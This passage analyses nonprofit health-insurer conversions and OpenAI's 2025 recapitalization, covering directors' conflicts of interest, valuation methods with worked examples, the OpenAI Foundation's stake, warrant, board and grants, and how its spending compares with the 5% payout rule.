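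| $200 million data deal with Reddit | 2024, before the recapitalization | Altman owned Reddit shares and took part in the talks | He had his own gain in mind |
| Computing deal with Cerebras | 2026, after the recapitalization | Altman and Brockman both held stakes | Their stakes influenced the choice of supplier |
| Proposed investment of about $500 million in Helion | The House committee's letter gives no date | Press reports say Altman proposed it | He wanted to raise the value of his own shares |

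Altman testified that he stayed out of discussions that might involve a conflict of interest, which he called routine practice. The Reddit deal was an exception. According to GeekWire, he said the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. If that is accurate, OpenAI's directors at least knew about his role, whereas CareFirst's chairman did not know what Neuberger was doing. A reviewer would still want minutes showing who agreed to the price.

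Profits from a supplier also differ from the payments Larsen blocked, which executives would have received because of the conversion. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is closer to those payments, because its value depended partly on the terms of the recapitalization. A reviewer judging that stake would need to know what he held before October 2025, what he received in exchange and whether he helped set the terms.

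In a letter of 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked about the board's safeguards against conflicts of interest. It cited press reports that OpenAI's directors had removed Altman in 2023 partly because they knew too little about his investments. The new board reportedly set up an audit committee to review conflicts but published no details. The House committee requested a briefing and all documents since 2015 on the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, with a deadline of 22 May. It wanted to know whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they own. The committee relied on press reports, not its own investigation, for its account of the Helion proposal, which would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value.

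On 12 May, Republican attorneys general asked the federal Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the same conflicts before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* puts their number at six. They were worried about state pension funds and small investors who would own OpenAI through index funds. The commission's job is to protect investors, so it could require OpenAI to disclose these interests without deciding whether the directors had served the charity.

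## Valuing what the charity is owed

Directors can follow proper procedure and still accept too little, so a regulator must also determine what the charity's business is worth. The usual standard is fair market value, the price that a willing, informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither had to make the deal. This value covers the whole operating business, including an insurer's customers, contracts and name, and the profits an owner could expect from them.

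### Why book value and past tax savings are the wrong measures

Book value is the assets on a balance sheet minus the debts. Accountants generally leave out things a business has built for itself, such as its reputation, so book value can be far too low. Premera, the Blue Cross plan for Washington and Alaska, announced in 2002 that it would convert to a for-profit and give stock to a nonprofit. Community Catalyst complained that the proposal did not specify whether the value of the stock would reflect the Blue Cross trademark, Premera's goodwill, its contracts with doctors and hospitals, and its subscriber lists.

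The abandoned Delaware deal of 1996 shows the difference between a charity's savings and its business. The nonprofit would have sold its whole business for only $5 million and ended up with $103 million, so nearly all of that must have been savings it already had.

Past tax savings are also a poor measure. The Los Angeles Times reported that the first payments Blue Cross of California agreed to make were meant to compensate the public for its tax-exempt status. But tax relief is only one of the things that help a charity grow. If a donor gives a charity land worth $1 million and the land is later worth $20 million, the charity must use all $20 million for its purpose. A charity's value can far exceed its tax savings. WellPoint's offer for CareFirst was about 100 times the premium tax that CareFirst's Maryland plan had saved in 2000, although CareFirst also owned two other plans.

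### Discounted cash flow

Valuers often begin by forecasting the cash a business will produce for its owners. They reduce each year's amount to what it is worth today, because money due later is worth less and may never arrive. The formula is:

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + T/(1 + r)ⁿ

V is the value today, C is the cash in each year, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors would want for taking the risk. T is the value in year n of all the cash from later years. If cash grows at a steady rate g after year n, T equals Cₙ × (1 + g)/(r − g).

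Suppose a nonprofit insurer is expected to produce $10 million next year, $11 million the year after and $12 million in the third year, then grow 3% a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the first three years are worth about $27 million today and all later years about $133 million, for a total of $160 million. At 12%, the total drops to $124 million, a loss of more than a fifth. Over 80% of the $160 million comes from the later years, which rest on an assumed growth rate instead of a detailed forecast.

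The forecasts usually come from the charity's own managers, who have a reason to forecast low if they hope to work for the buyer. Forecasts can also be too high. Stout, a firm that values hospitals for attorneys general, points out that a nonprofit hospital may receive money from a local tax district or a foundation that cannot legally continue after a for-profit takes over, so the valuer has to remove that money from the forecast.

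### Comparisons with other companies and sales

A valuer can also look at what investors pay for similar companies on the stock market. If listed insurers trade at 15 times their yearly profit, an insurer that earns $8 million might be worth $120 million.

This method can undervalue a nonprofit because a nonprofit may not have been trying to earn as much as a for-profit company would. Governing reported that Blue Cross plans as a whole had a profit margin of 0.8% in 1999, while those with publicly traded shares made 2.5%. An insurer with $1 billion of revenue would earn $8 million at the lower margin and $25 million at the higher one. At 15 times profit, it would be worth $120 million in the first case and $375 million in the second. A buyer who expected to reach the higher margin could afford to pay well over $120 million.

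Prices from earlier sales of whole companies are useful because they include payment for control. Stout notes that there have been plenty of hospital sales to compare. But past prices are a good guide only if the sellers got full value, and about half of the hospitals that GAO studied in the 1990s had received just one bid. If those hospitals sold for too little, using their prices as a benchmark would undervalue later ones too.

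When a hospital makes little or no profit, appraisers may value its buildings and equipment instead of its earnings. They often use replacement cost, which can overstate what these assets are worth. A hospital building has few other uses, and a buyer won't pay the full cost of replacing one that loses money.

Charity boards can also overstate what they are getting, because they often count the buyer's promise to invest in the hospital as part of the price. Stout objects that the buyer will own whatever it builds. If a company pays $50 million for a hospital and promises to spend $100 million improving it, the charity has received only $50 million.

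### What an auction can reveal

Competing bids show what buyers will pay, which no formula can do. Colorado's former insurance commissioner, Jack Ehnes, told Governing that bidding probably gives a better idea of a company's value than hearings or theoretical audits. His state's experience partly supports him. When Anthem set out to buy Colorado's Blue Cross plan in 1999, it first promised at least $100 million for a new foundation. After rivals appeared, it paid $155 million.

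However, the auction favored Anthem, which had lent the Colorado plan money on terms that penalized it for choosing another buyer. According to Community Catalyst, the plan would then have owed Anthem a $6 million fee, a higher interest rate on the loan and half of any amount above Anthem's bid. WellPoint had offered $266 million, $111 million more than Anthem, so accepting its bid would have cost the plan about $61.5 million in payments to Anthem, before any extra interest. WellPoint withdrew when the plan would not say whether it meant to enforce those terms.

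The higher offer might not have helped the charity much, because WellPoint had promised the foundation only $10 million more. But the penalties gave other bidders a reason to stay away. In court, consumer groups disputed only $5 million of the plan's value, a smaller issue than the terms that had driven WellPoint away. They argued that the fair market value was $160 million, which Anthem had offered if the plan stopped considering other bids, rather than $155 million. They lost on appeal, and Colorado's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2001.

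An auction also fails when the seller doesn't want the highest price. CareFirst invited two bidders and steered them towards a tie.

### What a share price leaves out

Once a company's shares trade publicly, anyone can value the company by multiplying the share price by the number of shares. The result is hard to dispute, and it can be updated daily without hiring an expert. Its main weakness is that the share price comes from trades too small to give the buyer control of the company. A buyer who wants enough shares to choose the directors usually has to pay more for each one, and the extra is called the control premium. If shares trade at $10 and a buyer pays $13 each for a majority, the premium is 30%.

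Investors may pay less for a company's shares if they expect a charity to sell a large block of them soon.

### Who pays the valuer, and what a fairness opinion establishes

Boards that sell a business commonly ask an investment bank or valuation firm for a fairness opinion. This is usually a short letter in which the adviser states that the price is fair "from a financial point of view." Advisers sometimes finish one in two to four weeks.

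In a fairness opinion, an adviser concludes only that the price was reasonable by its own calculations, on the information it had. Stout, which sells these opinions, explains that the adviser does not judge whether the charity should have sold at all or whether another deal would have been better. The adviser also does not consider whether patients will still get care. In the discounted cash flow example, an adviser who considered both discount rates could call $125 million fair, even if another buyer was ready to pay $160 million.

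The adviser's fee can also bias the valuation. CareFirst's bank stood to earn about 17 times as much if the sale closed as if it failed. The usual remedy is for the regulator to hire its own valuer, as California and Maryland did, and bill the parties. The valuer's fee should not depend on the outcome. The valuer then has no reason to want the deal to close, though it still has to rely heavily on the company's forecasts.

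### Blue Cross of California's two prices

Blue Cross of California first agreed to give $100 million and ended up giving about $3.2 billion, 32 times as much. Even that understates the difference because the $100 million was to arrive in yearly payments of $5 million over 20 years. At a discount rate of 8%, with each payment at the end of the year, those payments were worth:

$5 million × (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰)/0.08 = about $49 million

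The final settlement was about 65 times that amount. At a lower rate of 5%, the offer was worth $62 million, and the settlement was 51 times as large.

WellPoint's later growth explains only part of the gap. At the share price on the day of the first agreement, Blue Cross's stake was already worth about 45 times the present value of its offer. The legislators who negotiated the deal could have seen this without a valuer, because the share price was in the newspaper.

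Other supposed bargains are harder to judge. Governing called Nevada's $1.5 million a tiny fraction of its Blue Cross plan's charitable value. That may be right, but the plan was not appraised, and it owed Colorado's plan $9.8 million when the two merged, so it might not have been worth much. Governing also criticised Wisconsin for accepting a promised $250 million without a hearing or an audit to find the market value. Because neither state valued its plan, it is unclear how much the public lost.

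### The 26% stake in OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit received shares in the new company, not cash. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion when the recapitalization closed in October 2025, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion, which gives the same total. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI had no public share price, so the $500 billion figure rested on private valuations.

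The OpenAI Foundation also received a warrant, a contract that lets it acquire more shares later at a set price. The warrant pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that mark, the more shares the foundation gets. Because the test uses the price per share, OpenAI cannot meet it just by selling new shares to raise the company's total value.

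OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many shares the warrant could bring. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* cites a press report that the warrant could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own description, since $5 trillion is only ten times the starting value and the warrant should pay little at that point. The foundation's tax filing is more useful. According to a New York Times story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), it shows that at the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant. If so, the foundation's equity and warrant together were worth about 31% of the company's value.

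The foundation's stake has since grown in value. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. Investors had valued the company at $852 billion by May of that year, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. A 26% stake would be worth $222 billion at that valuation, so the coalition either used a lower valuation or allowed for new shares that had reduced the foundation's percentage. The growth does not settle whether the exchange was fair, because if the foundation should have received 40% of the company in 2025, the value of its shortfall has grown too.

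### Musk's bid for the nonprofit

In February 2025, when the plan was still to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for that control. *Why did Elon Musk just offer to buy control of OpenAI*, an essay written at the time, explains that the group also promised to match any higher bid. The offer set a price floor, since the board would have to explain why it was taking less from OpenAI's own investors.

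OpenAI dismissed Musk's bid as a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. Its lawyers added that the bid had no bearing on the new plan, because the nonprofit was no longer giving up control. Musk had reasons to make trouble for a competitor, and nobody tested whether he would have paid. But the second argument is better, because he was bidding for control of OpenAI along with the nonprofit's financial rights, and the foundation has kept formal control.

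The bid is still useful as a rough check. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion at the time, according to Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, so Musk's bid equaled 32% of the company's value. At that valuation, a 26% stake would have been worth only $78 billion. The foundation's $130 billion stake exceeds his bid because the company's valuation rose by two thirds in eight months.

### What control was worth

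The Musk essay gives 20% to 30% as the usual control premium and 70% as the upper end. At a $300 billion valuation, those figures would make control of OpenAI worth between $60 billion and $210 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had argued in *The Mask Comes Off* that a quarter of the company, the share reportedly on offer in 2024, would be a low payment even for control alone.

The argument that the nonprofit should be paid a premium for giving up control was strong against the 2024 plan, which would have taken away its power over the business. It is weaker against the final plan, because under California's 2025 memorandum the foundation keeps control for as long as it holds its special shares, and a seller has no claim to a premium for control it keeps.

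The foundation did give up some protection for its mission, though. Investors in the old company had agreed that its duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit. The new company's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the foundation's control was "illusory" because the foundation had never imposed its values on the company. If he is right, the foundation lost control in practice before 2025, and a regulator would have to ask what it should have been paid then.

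A market premium is also an odd way to price this kind of control. Ordinary buyers pay a premium because they expect to run the company more profitably or in their own interest. The foundation's control is valuable mainly because the foundation could act against shareholders' financial interests, for example by holding back an unsafe model. A regulator can't price that power from stock market comparisons, which is a good reason to insist that a charity keep such powers instead of selling them.

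### What the nonprofit gave up when the profit caps ended

OpenAI's 2019 structure capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they had put in. The multiple was 100 for some investors, so a $10 million investment on those terms could return up to $1 billion before further profits went to the nonprofit. In the new company, shareholders' returns have no cap.

The value of the nonprofit's old right depended on the total investors could receive before reaching their caps. The columnist Matt Levine once estimated this total at about $272 billion, according to Mowshowitz's later post, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The table uses that estimate to compare the old right with a 26% stake. It omits the nonprofit's own smaller capped stake and treats all payments as if they came at once.

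| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's share with caps at $272 billion | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus anything from the warrant |

The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same at about $368 billion. It gets more from ordinary shares below that figure and more from the old right above it, by a margin that grows as the figure rises.

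Uncertainty makes the old right more valuable. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing. The average payout is $500 billion, and 26% of that is still $130 billion. But the old right would pay $728 billion half the time, for an average of $364 billion. Much of its value therefore came from outcomes that might be unlikely, and two honest valuers who disagreed about the odds could reach very different answers.

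Public Citizen proposed a different test in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written in September 2025 when OpenAI was offering the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It wanted regulators to estimate what the company would be worth with the caps still in place, subtract that from $500 billion, and have the company pay at least the difference. This test measures the change in the company's total value, but the regulator needs to know what the nonprofit's own right was worth before the exchange. Ending the caps moves future profits from the nonprofit to the investors, and the total includes both of their shares. If the change moved $100 billion from one to the other and attracted no new money, the total would stay the same and the test would set the minimum payment at zero.

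Outsiders did not know what share of OpenAI's profits the nonprofit was entitled to. In 2024, when the company was worth $157 billion, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. The best clue was a tax filing in which OpenAI stated that it had no "controlled entities" as tax law defines them. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, inferred that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of future profits. That would have capped the value of its financial rights at $78.5 billion, not counting the value of its control over the company.

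### The case that the price was fair

OpenAI's defenders can point first to the process. The board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of the main aims of her review. She had her own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, analyse the deal before she decided not to object.

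They can also argue that the old right was worth less than it looks. It would have paid the nonprofit nothing beyond its own capped stake unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, whereas ordinary shares gain value from any success. Sam Altman said that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not with several strong ones. OpenAI also said the old structure was putting investors off. If the nonprofit had insisted on its full share of any enormous profits, the company might have lacked the money to compete and earn them.

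Critics have struggled to put firm numbers on the charity's loss. At the Musk trial, an expert named Schizer testified that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly in its dealings with the for-profit and with Microsoft. John Coates of Harvard Law School replied that some of these opinions lacked quantitative analysis, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, but the jurors did not have to resolve the disagreement.

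### The case that it was too low

Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly over $500 billion, even if its control is as strong as before. He argues that most of what OpenAI might earn would have come above the caps on investors' returns. He also doubts that fundraising required removing the caps, since the company could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on existing ones, who instead received a large gain for nothing. Obsolete adds that caps matter only if a company does extraordinarily well, so investors would be unlikely to press for their removal unless they saw a real chance of that.

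Mowshowitz's numbers are high. A loss of $250 billion on top of the $130 billion stake would mean that the nonprofit had owned at least 76% of a $500 billion company, well above the half that Chan Loui inferred. A loss of $500 billion on top of that stake would exceed the company's entire value at the time, so it makes sense only at a later, higher valuation. Mowshowitz first assumed that the $500 billion valuation left out the nonprofit's share and then corrected himself. He also thinks Levine's $272 billion figure was too low when Levine gave it and would need to rise to reflect later investments. A higher figure helps OpenAI, because the more investors could take before the caps applied, the less was left for the nonprofit.

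Even so, the more modest version of his argument holds up fairly well. If the caps totaled $272 billion and the company was worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's old right was worth at least $228 billion. In exchange, the nonprofit received shares and a warrant worth about $157 billion, using the tax filing's figure for the warrant. That leaves a shortfall of at least $71 billion. The shortfall could disappear if the caps totaled $350 billion, or if the company would have been worth less than about $430 billion with the caps in place. Both are possible, since investors already expected the caps to be removed when they valued the company at $500 billion.

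The nonprofit probably gave up more than it got, judging by the public figures, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much. Moelis presumably had the investment contracts and the company's forecasts, which would resolve most of these questions. Jennings's announcement included none of Moelis's figures. Maryland let the public see Blackstone's valuation of CareFirst, including its assumptions, and the model act would have required the same disclosure from the experts in this case.

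## Paying the charity and setting up the foundation

Once a regulator has settled what a charity should receive, it has to decide how the buyer or the new company will pay, in cash or shares, and who will hold the proceeds. The charity that receives them needs a legal form, a purpose and a board. State regulators influenced all of these decisions when Blue Cross of California converted in 1996. According to Community Catalyst, they hired consultants to advise on the price and on the mission, governance and structure of two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

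### Cash or shares

Cash is the simpler payment. A foundation can spread it over many investments and start making grants immediately, as Colorado's did with the $155 million it received from Anthem. But cash fixes the price at closing, so if the valuation was too low, the charity never recovers the difference. And a nonprofit that converts without being sold has no buyer to provide the cash.

Shares let the charity benefit if the company turns out to be worth more than the valuers thought, but they also tie its income to one company. Suppose a foundation holds 10 million shares worth $40 each and plans to give away 5% of their value, or $20 million, each year. If the share price falls to $28, the foundation loses $120 million, equal to six years of planned grants.

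Foundations that took Blue Cross shares mostly did well. Missouri's foundation received stock that Governing valued at about $400 million, and by about 2008 it had $1.2 billion, according to *Health plan foundations how well are they spending money*, an article in the trade magazine Managed Care. Wisconsin's plan promised its foundation $250 million, and Managed Care later put the foundation's assets at $600 million. These figures come from different dates and include returns on other investments, but a foundation that received cash in 2000 would have been unlikely to triple its money in eight years while making grants.

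The proposed payment can change from stock to cash during a review, as it did with Colorado's Blue Cross plan. In January 1997, before Anthem became involved, the plan proposed to give all the stock of a new holding company to two foundations. Community representatives objected to parts of the proposal. In May the plan offered instead to sell shares to the public and give the net proceeds to a single foundation, which would have held cash from the start.

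A foundation that receives most of a Blue Cross company's stock can't keep all of it. The national Blue Cross association limits how much of a for-profit licensee any one holder can own or vote, so that an outsider can't take over a plan that uses the Blue Cross brand. The limit for an institutional investor has typically been just under 10% of the votes. New foundations started far above that, so they usually had to put the excess shares in a voting trust, whose trustee voted them under agreed rules, and reduce their holdings over several years.

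This arrangement kept the foundation independent of the company and forced the foundation to diversify. Until it did, however, it carried the risk of a business it could not direct, and other investors knew that large sales were coming.

### The legal form

Most conversion foundations have been either private foundations, which are charities typically funded by an endowment, or social welfare organisations, which are also exempt from income tax but face looser rules. OpenAI's nonprofit is a public charity, a third type that usually gets much of its money from the public.

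| | Private foundation | Social welfare organisation | Public charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax code section | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(3) |
| Minimum yearly payout | About 5% of investment assets, counting administrative costs | None | None |
| Limit on owning one company | Generally 20% of the voting stock | None | Generally none |
| Lobbying | Almost entirely barred | Allowed in support of its purpose | Allowed within limits |

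The ownership limit matters most when the charity receives shares. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces an IRS page, notes that the foundation must subtract its insiders' holdings from the 20% limit. The limit rises to 35% if an unrelated party effectively controls the company. A private foundation that exceeds the limit because of a gift generally has five years to sell the excess.

California used both of the usual forms. The California Endowment is a private foundation, and the California HealthCare Foundation is a social welfare organisation. The social welfare form suited the HealthCare Foundation because it took Blue Cross's 80% stake in WellPoint, and a private foundation could normally keep only 20%.

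The drawback is that no federal rule requires a social welfare organisation to spend. *Health Philanthropy in California* (Ferris and Graddy, 2001) reports that the Endowment made $103.3 million in health grants in the state in 1999, and the HealthCare Foundation $12.4 million. The Endowment was about four times as large when Managed Care compared them some years later, so size explains perhaps half of the gap. Grant totals also exclude what a foundation spends on its own projects.

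Colorado's change of plan in 1997 altered the payment and replaced the two proposed foundations, which would have been social welfare organisations, with a single 501(c)(3) foundation.

### How close the purpose must stay

The cy pres doctrine calls for a new purpose near the old one, but a health insurer's purpose can be read narrowly, as paying for the care of people who can't get insurance, or broadly, as health. Most conversion foundations chose the broad reading. New Hampshire's, formed from the sale of the state's Blue Cross plan, used the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being.

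Regulators can write limits into a foundation's founding documents. Ferris and Graddy found that 85% of the California conversion foundations they reviewed had legal restrictions on what they could fund. Many could work only in certain places. The limits were tightest for foundations created from hospital sales after the attorney general's office became involved. These foundations had to follow the pattern of the old hospital's work.

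A local hospital's purpose is easier to continue than an insurer's, because the hospital served identifiable people in one area. An insurer's money could reasonably pay for clinics, research or prevention, but a broad reading of its purpose can also cover work far removed from health insurance. The California Wellness Foundation, created in Health Net's conversion, awards a $25,000 peace prize to people who work against violence. The foundation treats violence as a public health problem, which is defensible, but a subscriber to the old health plan might not have seen the connection.

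Phillip Isenberg, the former legislator who had pressed Blue Cross of California to pay, told *Managed Care* that foundations could spend their money on "whatever they want" as long as they obeyed the laws, which he said were broad. His remark is a good reason to settle a foundation's purpose before the conversion closes.

### Who picks the board

Whoever chooses a foundation's first directors has a lasting influence, because boards usually choose their own successors. An executive search consortium helped find the California Endowment's first directors. Community Catalyst, which criticised many other conversions, called the selection extremely thorough.

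Connecticut set up a separate trust to represent the community, and the trust appointed the board of the foundation that Anthem's settlement paid for. This kept both Anthem and elected officials from appointing the board directly.

In 1998 Colorado's insurance commissioner approved bylaws that gave a community advisory committee a role in nominating the foundation's directors. Governor Bill Owens later asked the foundation to let him appoint them without any community process, and a new commissioner agreed in July 1999 without a hearing. Consumer groups protested, the commissioner held a hearing that September, and the parties settled. Under the settlement, a seven-member committee proposes three people for each vacancy. The governor must pick one of them and can remove his appointees only for cause. But the foundation's board appoints the committee, so the directors still influence who succeeds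 them.

The foundation's board also needs to be independent of the converted company. If the same people run both, they may keep the company's shares too long or fund projects that help its business. The advocates' model act required this separation, and California kept its health foundations separate from the companies whose conversions funded them.

### Empire Blue Cross and New York's budget

New York took most of the money. In 2002 Governor George Pataki, who was running for a third term, persuaded the legislature to let Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield become a for-profit company. Empire was then worth about $1 billion. In exchange for the conversion, 95% of that value would pay for raises for unionised health workers, and a new foundation would get the other 5%, about $50 million.

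Consumers Union and others sued, but in 2005 the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, upheld the arrangement. According to Managed Care, the court found that the state had the constitutional authority to take the proceeds as long as it spent them on health.

The final amounts were probably much larger. The New York State Health Foundation, which received the 5%, had $270 million by about 2008. Some of that may be investment returns, but if the foundation's shares grew that much, the state's did too.

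Governors who wanted money from the conversions argued that tax exemptions had built up the plans, so the money belonged to the public, which the government represents. This argument is weak because a charity's duty does not come from its tax exemption. New York could make the better argument that elected legislators, unlike a foundation's directors, answer to voters, and that health workers' pay is a health expense.

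Even so, the arrangement gave the state a conflict of interest. A state that will receive 95% of the proceeds has a reason to approve a conversion whether or not it is good for patients. Spending the money on raises also uses it up within a few years, while an endowment can last indefinitely.

Other states diverted money too. When Virginia's Blue Cross plan converted in 1996, the legislature put $175 million into the general budget and required no foundation. Wisconsin's foundation had to pass its assets to two medical schools. In Missouri, Governor Matt Blunt pressed the state's foundation to hand over $51 million a year for underfunded state programmes. Its director refused, and two bills to give the governor control of the foundation failed.

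### What the foundations hold and how they spend it

By 1999 California had more than 20 health conversion foundations with over $7 billion, more than half of the national total. Managed Care later counted about 30 across the country that came from health plans alone, with $9 billion between them. The largest it listed were:

| Foundation | Source | Assets around 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| California Endowment | Blue Cross of California | $3.5 billion |
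| Missouri Foundation for Health | Missouri's Blue Cross plan | $1.2 billion |
| California Wellness Foundation | Health Net | $1.1 billion |
| California HealthCare Foundation | Blue Cross of California | $850 million |
| New York State Health Foundation | Empire | $270 million |

Managed Care took 5% of these foundations' assets to estimate that they spent $450 million a year, but some of them had no duty to pay out 5%. Ferris and Graddy reported actual grants for California. In 1999 the state's conversion foundations gave almost $198 million to health work there, less than 3% of their assets. That figure excludes administrative costs, and three of the foundations made no grants that year, perhaps because they were new. The Endowment and California Wellness made about three quarters of the grants.

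Some of the money clearly helped. The two Blue Cross foundations in California spent $11 million on a computer system that replaced several 28-page applications for public benefits with a half-hour online check. A much smaller foundation in Portland, Oregon, with a $1.3 million endowment, bought a washing machine for a bedridden woman.

Critics thought much of the spending achieved little. Aaron Dorfman, who directed the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, complained of "mediocre funding of status-quo health programs" and said foundations did not evaluate their programmes rigorously enough. A 2003 study by the consulting firm LECG, cited in Managed Care, also found little systematic analysis of whether the foundations' grants worked. Missouri's foundation hired its first full-time evaluator about seven years after it opened.

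New foundations made the most mistakes because they felt pressure to give money away before they had enough staff or a settled mission. A former California Wellness executive recalled that the foundation committed $60 million over ten years to preventing youth violence. One of the groups it funded, an alliance of nonprofits in Fresno, was not equipped for the work and faltered.

Few officials were watching for worse problems. One law professor counted 17 states where the attorney general's office had no lawyer working on nonprofit oversight.

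Gary Mendoza, who negotiated the California deal, thought foundations could do more charitable work than nonprofit insurers, because competitors would undercut insurers that tried. He had an interest in defending his own settlement. But Dorfman, a critic of foundations, largely agreed, because he thought the old nonprofit plans had delivered little more public benefit than for-profit ones.

### The OpenAI Foundation's board and staff

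The OpenAI Foundation differs from these foundations on all four choices. It was paid in shares, and its deal doesn't require it to sell them. It is a public charity, it has the same mission as the company, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, the foundation had eight directors. Seven of them, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said that the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together.

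Three directors joined the foundation's board in 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince, both finance executives, joined it and the company's board in July. Not For Private Gain noted that their companies are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September, but has only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, and then founded a nonprofit that studies the same problem. The OpenAI Foundation said that he would remain an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre but recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

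His appointment met a condition of the 2025 memorandum, which required a second director who served only the foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, published by the company's critics in October 2026, pointed out that this still left nine of 11 directors on both boards. Christiano and Kolter can ask hard questions but can't outvote the other nine.

Directors' pay is another link between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 lists most of the outside directors as working about five hours a week. The nonprofit paid them nothing, but related organisations, presumably the for-profit side, paid Bret Taylor, the chair, and two others $140,000 each. The return predates the recapitalization, so the arrangement may have changed. A reviewer would want to know whether it has, because directors who depend on the company for their fees may find the company harder to overrule.

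The same return lists one employee. In March 2026, the foundation announced its first senior hires (Taylor 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at another funder, would lead its work on diseases, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba its work on AI resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with the risks of AI. The foundation also named a finance chief, a head of work with nonprofits and a director of operations. Three of the five had worked at OpenAI.

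These are mostly grantmaking and administrative jobs. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the staff helped the directors oversee the company, and the foundation still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He had been asked about safety research, which the foundation isn't meant to do, so his answer may mean less than his critics think, though it is consistent with the foundation's hiring.

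### The foundation's grants and the 5% rule

The foundation's grantmaking started small. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $7.5 million in 2024, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Most of the 2025 money came from a $50 million fund for community groups. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation in California, called it "an embarrassingly small amount". In October 2026 the foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in a second round. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes these grants as unrestricted and says they do not require anyone to use a particular AI product.

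In March 2026 Taylor announced a much larger plan. The foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Part of this would count towards an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. That commitment has no public timetable.

A private foundation of the same size would have to spend several times as much:

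| Basis for the calculation | Value | 5% of that value | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares at closing, October 2025 | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 0.8% |
| Shares at the end of 2025 | $140.2 billion | $7 billion | 0.7% |
| Shares and rights to more shares, end of 2025 | $167 billion | $8.4 billion | 0.6% |
| Not For Private Gain's estimate, September 2026 | $200 billion | $10 billion | 0.5% |

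The 5% rule does not apply, because the foundation is legally a public charity despite its name. Some commentators speculated that the recapitalization had turned it into a private foundation. Tax law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for another category, usually by getting enough support from the public. OpenAI's nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024, but the usual test covers five years of support, and there are other ways to qualify. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper from UCLA's nonprofit law programme, Aprill concludes that it is still a public charity. Not For Private Gain's list of commitments from the agreements with the two states doesn't include a minimum payout either.

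The foundation has fair reasons to start below 5%. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly when Taylor announced the plan, so the foundation could not easily sell them, and the early conversion foundations showed the risks of hurrying. But OpenAI's leaders expect AI to change the world quickly. Not For Private Gain notes that Altman said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, money that arrives in ten years may come too late for much of the foundation's purpose.

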